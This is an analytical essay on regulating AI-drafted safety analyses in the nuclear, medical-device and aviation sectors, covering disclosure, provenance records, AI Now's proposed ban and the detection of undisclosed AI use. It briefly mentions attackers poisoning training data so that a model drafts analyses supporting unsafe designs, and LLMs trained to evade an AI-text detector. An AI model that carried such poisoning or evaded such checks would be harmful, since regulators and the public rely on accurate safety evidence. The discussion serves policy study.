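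ONR (2025) had also announced that it would use AI to help redraft its own assessment principles, under human oversight. ONR's specialists would first review the principles in their own fields, and the public would comment on the draft. The plan caused some confusion. According to a summary in CND Salisbury's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a post by a local anti-nuclear group, New Civil Engineer reported in September 2025 that ONR was considering "AI-enhanced drafting" of nuclear safety assessments. That sounds like a plan to let AI write the evidence.

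In the consultation document, ONR wrote that it had used AI, with human oversight, to enhance the drafting. The disclosure resembles one an operator might make, although this document sets out principles and is not a safety case. ONR did not specify which passages the AI had changed, so a reader who wanted to know whether the AI had altered the meaning of a principle would have to compare the old and new versions.

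### What the British sandbox adds

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is about AI used in nuclear operations. A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators discuss a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. This one ran until March 2026 and covered AI that finds defects in X-ray images of welds and AI that helps sort or measure nuclear waste. ONR stresses that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

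Some of ONR's findings still apply to drafting tools. Operators that buy AI from a supplier need enough in-house knowledge to judge it, and they remain legally accountable even if the supplier takes on some of the governance. ONR also notes that an AI trained for a single task is easier to check than a general-purpose generative AI.

The weld inspection shows why. One AI component would sort the images into cleared and defective, and a radiographer would look only at a sample of its decisions. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. A company could meet this target by showing the AI 29 different welds with known defects, if the AI found every one. An AI that detected only 90% of defects would pass such a test less than 5% of the time:

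0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

A regulator has no comparable set of known answers for checking an LLM's list of a new reactor's hazards, so it has to rely much more on human oversight.

The British safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) as research for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The paper lists generating safety cases among the possible uses of LLMs in the nuclear industry and warns of "plausible yet wrong" output. It also warns that companies often add a person to an AI system as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors that are hard to detect.

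Most of the rules in this field make somebody responsible for an AI-drafted analysis, which gives a company a strong reason to check it, but they do much less to ensure that the person who signs has the time, the drawings and the knowledge to find what is wrong.

Adelard's companion study, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), concluded that the British nuclear industry still needed a core set of principles for AI, including AI that generates evidence for safety cases. It also rated the risk of AI in plant control systems partly by whether people or monitors could detect a failure. An AI failure with a significant effect on safety counts as a medium risk if they can detect it and a high risk if they can't. Idaho's wrong leak limit would count as a high risk if the same scale applied to documents. The guide that ONR published three months later covers two of the missing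 principles, disclosure and oversight, but its paragraph on AI does not distinguish errors that are easy to notice from those that are hard to notice.

The table summarises the main duties in each sector. "Not mentioned" means that the general rules described above do not refer to AI.

| Sector | Who answers for errors | Must the applicant disclose AI use? | Must the tool be qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
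| Medicines, US | Manufacturer | Not mentioned | FDA's letter required human review of the output, not a test of the tool |
| Medical devices, US | Manufacturer | Not mentioned, but ISO 14971 requires the names of the people who did the analysis | Validation according to risk, if the tool is part of the quality system |
| Aircraft | Applicant | Not mentioned | For aircraft software, yes, if the tool replaces required work and nobody fully verifies its output; for safety assessments, only by analogy |
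| Reactors, US | Applicant or licence holder | Not mentioned | Verify the program beforehand or its results each time |
| Reactors, Britain | Licence holder | Yes, under guidance rather than law | The guide's paragraph on AI requires oversight, not qualification |

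## Should regulators treat AI-drafted evidence differently?

Some critics think current rules are far too lax for AI-drafted analyses, while others see no reason to treat AI drafts differently. They disagree partly about how accurate the drafts are, but more fundamentally about whether a safety analysis is only a document for the regulator to check or also work that the applicant's engineers need to do themselves.

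### Judging evidence on its content

The NRC comes closest to treating all evidence alike. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, the agency does not regulate AI as a separate technology but considers how companies use it in activities the agency already regulates. Its staff reviewed the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. The NRC still cited that finding in November 2026. The review covered every use of AI in the industry and came 17 months before the Gordian demonstration, so it is weak evidence that the rules suit AI-drafted safety analyses specifically.

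One argument for equal treatment is that a leak limit is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. Certifiers already accept work from consultants, new graduates and tired engineers without asking who wrote each page, and the applicant is responsible for all of it. A special rule would also become outdated, because one based on GPT-4o's mistakes would still burden applicants who use much better models.

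Delay also has drawbacks, as NuScale's seven years of licensing showed. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes a slow approval process while American demand for electricity is rising. If a new reactor or a better infusion pump arrives a year late, people use the older and possibly more dangerous alternative for another year.

Delay is a good argument against banning AI-drafted evidence, but a poor one against requiring disclosure. An engineer who spent two minutes recording the origin of each row in a 1,000-row hazard analysis would need about 33 hours, and the drafting tool could fill in much of the record automatically.

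Siddique gives the main objection to treating AI-drafted and human-drafted evidence equally. Two FMEA tables can look identical even though engineers thought hard about one and merely approved the other after an AI system wrote it. Identical tables omit the same hazards, but the certifier doesn't know what those hazards are, and how people searched for hazards is evidence about what a table omits. Similarly, a doctor's letter reading "no tumour found" is much stronger evidence if the doctor did a scan.

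Checking the content doesn't remove the difference unless the check is very good. Suppose 10% of the tables that engineers write with enough time omit a serious hazard, compared with 30% of skimmed AI drafts, and a certifier notices half of these omissions. Among the tables that pass, the shares that still omit a serious hazard are:

engineers' tables: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5%

skimmed AI drafts: 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18%

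If the certifier noticed every omission, both figures would be zero. Treating AI-drafted and human-drafted evidence the same therefore works well when the certifier can check the whole document against a reliable source, but badly when nobody has a complete list of hazards.

The same reasoning applies to careless work by people, as the Nimrod safety case showed, so a certifier has reason to ask every applicant how they did the analysis, including those who used no AI.

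### The case for a ban

Guerra and Khlaaf wrote *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025) for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large AI companies. They argue that companies hoping to speed up nuclear licensing with AI have misunderstood what licensing is for. Regulators want licensing documents because the people responsible for a hazard must understand and control it, a requirement that Britain's nuclear safety principles state directly. Engineers gain that understanding by doing the analysis, which requires them to work out what could go wrong, compare possible designs and explain why the one they chose is safe.

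Drawing a fault tree can make a plant safer before a regulator has read anything. An engineer drawing the tree for the cooling system has to decide what belongs under "valve fails to open". While doing so, they may notice that both valves depend on a command from the same controller, and add a handle so that an operator can open one valve manually. If an AI tool draws the tree instead, it may include the controller failure and calculate the right probability, but an engineer who skims the result could approve the number without thinking of adding a handle.

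This is the best argument for a ban because it holds even if the AI makes no mistakes. The argument also has support from people who don't call for a ban. In their presentation *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) maintain that thinking is the hard part of a safety case and that no tool can automate it. They ask how much a company can save by automating the typing, and whether that saving is worth any risk to safety.

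Graydon and Lehman also found little evidence that the tools work. Of 14 publications on LLMs and safety cases, eight reported a test. Some tested an LLM's knowledge of notation, which online manuals already explain. Others compared its output with small academic examples that may have been in its training data. Newer studies have used better models and records from industry, but they still don't show how well engineers supervise a tool that drafts a full safety case. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing LLMs with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters, which seems a fair test.

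Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on accuracy is less convincing. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The test consisted of short factual questions that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult, and the models answered from memory, whereas a drafting tool searches the project's documents. The percentages also aren't comparable, because 99% reliability means that a safety system works 99 times out of 100 when the plant needs it, not that 99% of the sentences in a document are correct.

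They also expect that careful review would take longer than writing the documents without AI, and cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. AI could also slow down work on safety analyses, but the study involved a different job and tools from early 2025.

The security risks deserve more attention. An attacker who planted false information in a model's training data could cause it to draft an analysis that supports an unsafe design. Companies might also have to give AI suppliers sensitive reactor data. Running the model on a secure government system, as Idaho did, reduces the risk of exposing that data but does little to protect against false training data.

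AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from that process. The page makes no exception for converting a finished analysis into another format or for checking a draft. Read literally, the ban would forbid using an LLM to check each number against its source, which would have caught Idaho's wrong leak limit.

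The ban is also part of a wider campaign against the growth of data centres. AI Now Institute wants policymakers to reject a rapid expansion of nuclear power for AI companies, so it would lose little from slower licensing. People who want more reactors will see the delay as a bigger drawback. The institute's opposition to the expansion helps explain why it prefers a ban to narrower limits, but doesn't weaken the argument about understanding.

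A ban on AI-drafted analyses would also leave much of the problem in place. Companies already buy safety analyses from consultants, and their own engineers can fail to learn from those just as easily. If a regulator wants a company's engineers to understand the analysis, it has to test their understanding directly, whoever wrote it.

### How people who draft with AI reply

People who build or sell drafting tools mostly address the objection about accuracy. Mandelli, of Idaho National Laboratory, wants every factual claim in an AI-drafted reactor document tied to a specific place in a source, so that NRC reviewers can check it. Mandelli also wants figures such as the reactor's power to be the same in every section, and every required topic to be included. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, responds similarly to the NASA research: it considers LLMs useful for drafting safety cases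 as long as engineers restrict them to verifiable sources.

Other work at the laboratory shows that this is still a goal. In Idaho National Laboratory's *AI approach to interpret TS* (2026), researchers used a specialised prompt to generate much of a licence amendment request, which a plant operator files to change the terms of its licence. The LLM still hallucinated. The researchers plan to improve its document search, verify the source text and make it rely less on what it learned in training. They also want to record how an experienced person drafts a request so the LLM can follow the same steps.

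Better sourcing would prevent many wrong numbers, but an engineer can still approve a perfectly sourced fault tree without understanding it, which is Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection. Teaching the LLM to copy an expert's steps could make this worse, because the LLM would take over more of the work that people learn from.

A better reply is that some of the work teaches nobody anything. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes struggle that produces understanding from struggle that is merely inefficient. For the cooling system, working out whether the two pumps share a power supply produces understanding, while renumbering 300 cross-references is merely inefficient. AI could remove the inefficient work and give engineers more time to think, provided their managers don't cut the schedule.

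Bloomfield admits that the two are hard to separate, because editorial problems sometimes lead to "Eureka moments". An engineer who can't fit two rows under one heading may realise that they describe different hazards.

AI can sometimes help people understand a safety case. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form. It changed or lost the meaning of 36 (about 13%). For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". Bloomfield suggests that a claim that is hard to translate may be too complicated and need attention, so translation errors can help engineers find claims to review.

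In another experiment, Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in a report on a nuclear safety project. The chatbots identified the general type of defeater he considered most important, but not the specific one. Bloomfield found the exchange helpful for understanding but "somewhat addictive", and warned that it can displace a person's own thinking. These are one expert's impressions, but they suggest that how engineers use such a tool affects whether it builds their understanding or replaces it.

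### Accepting AI drafts on conditions

Bloomfield proposes that, for now, engineers should have to justify using AI, and expects that they may one day have to justify not using it. A regulator could apply this by accepting AI drafts only with evidence of how the applicant produced them.

The simplest condition is a provenance record, which shows who or what produced each part of a document, from which sources, and who checked it. For the cooling system, part of the record might look like this:

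| Item in the analysis | Proposed by | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure rate of 0.0001 per hour | LLM (version and date recorded) | Plant maintenance records | Engineer A looked up the value |
| Both valves wait for the same controller | Engineer B, before anyone ran the AI | Control drawing | Engineer A traced the signal |
| Operator will respond to the low-flow alarm within ten minutes | LLM (version and date recorded) | None found | None yet |

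A certifier with only an hour would start with the third row. Without the record, all three items would look equally well supported.

In *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a newsletter post responding to the Gordian demonstration, fissionstack predicts that an NRC reviewer will eventually ask which version of a model wrote a section, whether the tool's settings have changed since, and whether anyone can verify the work of an AI reviewer. The post calls the tool worth having and finds no fault in the demonstration, but raises concerns that the Department of Energy also plans to have an AI agent judge whether documents are ready for the NRC, and that no formal rules distinguish a tightly limited tool from a riskier one.

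The post suggests borrowing from nuclear material accounting, in which operators track uranium and plutonium and stop work if the records have a gap. For AI, a gap in the logs would automatically lower the trust placed in the system until someone independent had checked it. Complete logs would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but a perfect record of how Idaho's tool wrote 10,500 would not make the leak limit correct. The analogy also fails for omissions, because missing uranium shows up as a difference between two measurements and a log has no such difference to reveal a missing hazard.

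Regulators could also set stricter conditions where an error would do more harm, as aviation already does. However, the harm rating often comes from the analysis itself. Boeing rated the danger of MCAS too low, so a graded rule would have applied weaker conditions to one of the most dangerous functions on the aircraft. People should therefore settle the rating before they see any AI draft, and certifiers should be suspicious of a low rating for a new function.

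Siddique would have assessors examine the applicant's whole way of working, instead of qualifying the AI tool alone, and proposes three questions:

1. Which arrangement of people and AI did the applicant use for each part of the analysis?
2. If AI went first, is there evidence that it performs well enough on comparable tasks to avoid making the analysis worse?
3. Where did the safety claims come from, and did people do more than edit them?

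The first question is easy to answer and very useful. Very few applicants today have the measurements to answer the second properly, and Siddique would expect those who don't to justify the risk explicitly. A certifier can test the answer to the third by comparing the AI's first draft with the final version. If an LLM listed 200 hazards and the engineers changed only the wording, either the draft was excellent or the engineers didn't review it carefully.

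Applicants could learn to write good answers to all three questions, perhaps with an LLM's help, but understanding is much harder to fake in an interview. A certifier could ask the responsible engineer to explain, without the tool, what happens to the cooling system if the controller sends no command, and why the team rejected a design with two controllers. An hour of such questions would test the engineer's understanding, which Guerra and Khlaaf care about most. It would not reveal a hazard that neither the engineer nor the certifier had thought of.

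To look for those, the regulator can have its own engineers analyse a small part of the system before they see the applicant's version. Suppose they find ten hazards in one subsystem. If the applicant's analysis omits 20% of all hazards at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is missing from it is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If the analysis omits only 5%, the chance falls to about 40%. One sample is therefore a good way to catch a poor analysis but can easily miss a slightly incomplete one. Sampling also takes up the regulator's skilled staff time, so it is the hardest condition to apply widely.

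### Can a regulator detect undisclosed AI use?

Most of these conditions depend on applicants admitting that they used AI. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested whether software can distinguish AI-written safety cases from human-written ones. They collected 46 cases written by people and 217 written by GPT-4o. Their program represents each case as a network, where the points are claims or pieces of evidence and the lines are the links between them. It converts the text at each point into an embedding, combines it with those of neighbouring points, and classifies the whole case as human or AI.

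The best versions were right in 70 of the 72 test cases (97.2%). But GPT-4o had written 61 of the 72, so a program that always answered "AI" would have scored 84.7%.

The test included only 11 human-written cases. The reported F1 score of 0.984 implies that the program wrongly labelled one or two of these as AI, a false-alarm rate of 9% or 18%. Suppose a regulator receives 200 safety cases, and 20 of them are undisclosed AI drafts. Even if the program caught all 20, it would also wrongly flag between 16 and 33 cases from honest applicants.

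The program's real performance could be much worse, because 39 of the 46 human-written cases came from a single collection about drones. These used a different format from all of GPT-4o's cases, so the program may have learned to recognise the format instead of the author. GPT-4o's cases also originally had no links between their parts, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them with a separate prompt. They acknowledge that the program may be detecting traces of that prompt.

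The study included no other LLM and no AI-drafted cases that a person had then edited, which are what a regulator would normally receive. Detection could also get harder, because Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using their program to improve AI-written cases, and an LLM trained to pass its checks would learn to avoid the patterns it detects. They intend the program to flag documents for closer inspection, and it isn't nearly reliable enough to prove that an applicant lied.

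A regulator can enforce disclosure of AI use without a tool that detects AI-written text. It can require a signed statement about AI use, ask to see earlier drafts and the AI tool's logs, and protect employees who report a false statement. In the American nuclear industry, a materially false statement would already break the rule on complete and accurate information. These methods won't catch everyone, but they make concealment riskier because several people at the company would have to take part.

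### Concealment, and what counts as AI-drafted

Heavy burdens on AI drafts would give applicants a reason to hide them. Suppose disclosure leads to a three-month delay that costs the company $3 million, and a company that conceals its AI use has a 5% chance of getting caught. To deter a company that cares only about money, the penalty would have to exceed

$3 million / 0.05 = $60 million

If disclosure costs only $10,000 of staff time, a penalty of $200,000 is enough to deter concealment. A regulator that wants honest answers should therefore keep the cost of disclosure low and save the expensive conditions for analyses where an error could kill people, although those are also the analyses where a company would gain most from concealment.

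If regulators asked every applicant who looked for hazards, how long they took and what they checked, companies would gain much less by hiding their use of AI. These questions would also expose human-written analyses copied from earlier projects. The disadvantage is more paperwork for companies that already do careful work without AI.

Regulators will soon learn very little from the label "AI-drafted". Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report by IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the 94 American reactors were offered AI tools this year and that most accepted. A rule covering any document prepared with AI would apply to an analysis in which an LLM corrected the spelling. If the rule covered only documents written entirely by AI, a company could avoid it by having an engineer rewrite the introduction.

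A more useful rule would base disclosure on what the AI decided. If it only reworded a hazard that an engineer had already identified, little or no disclosure would be needed. If it proposed a hazard, chose a failure rate, drew a fault-tree gate or rated a severity, that would need an entry in the provenance record. Search is harder to classify, because a document the tool fails to find can leave a gap in an analysis that an engineer wrote alone. A sensible compromise is to name the search tool once and list the documents it could search, without recording every query.

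### A device file and a flight-critical fault tree

Two cases show the practical differences between these positions most clearly. In the first, a maker of infusion pumps has an LLM move an approved table of 200 hazards into a new template. In the second, an aircraft maker has an LLM draft a new fault tree for software that can move a control surface without a command from the pilots. AI Now's proposed ban covers only nuclear permitting, so the second row of the table extends AI Now's reasoning to other industries.

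| Position | Hazard table in a new format | New flight-critical fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Accept after the usual review | Accept if the usual review finds no serious fault |
| Ban | Reformat the table without generative AI | Engineers draw the tree themselves |
| Conditional acceptance | Brief disclosure and an automatic comparison with the old table | Engineers do their own analysis first; the certifier interviews them and has one branch analysed independently |

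For the hazard table, equal treatment and conditional acceptance lead to almost the same result. Ordinary software can confirm that all 200 rows remain and that no words or ratings have changed, and it would catch any hazards the LLM had wrongly merged. A ban would add cost with little benefit, since people also make mistakes when they copy tables. An engineer might notice an old error while copying, but a company that wants to find such errors can schedule a proper review of the hazards.

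The fault tree divides all three. Experience can't confirm its result in any useful time, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to complete a billion flight hours. The certifier therefore has to rely on the reasoning in the tree and on the people who produced it, so the case for equal treatment is much weaker here than for the hazard table.

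Suppose the certifier checks every gate and failure rate in the AI's fault tree and finds nothing wrong. Under equal treatment, the certifier would accept the tree. A supporter of a ban would object that the engineers have not learned how the function can fail, and so may not recognise the danger when someone later modifies the software. Under conditional acceptance, the certifier would ask the engineers to explain the tree and would reject it if they couldn't. If they can explain it, and had identified the same main causes of failure in their own analysis before seeing the AI's, a ban would add very little.
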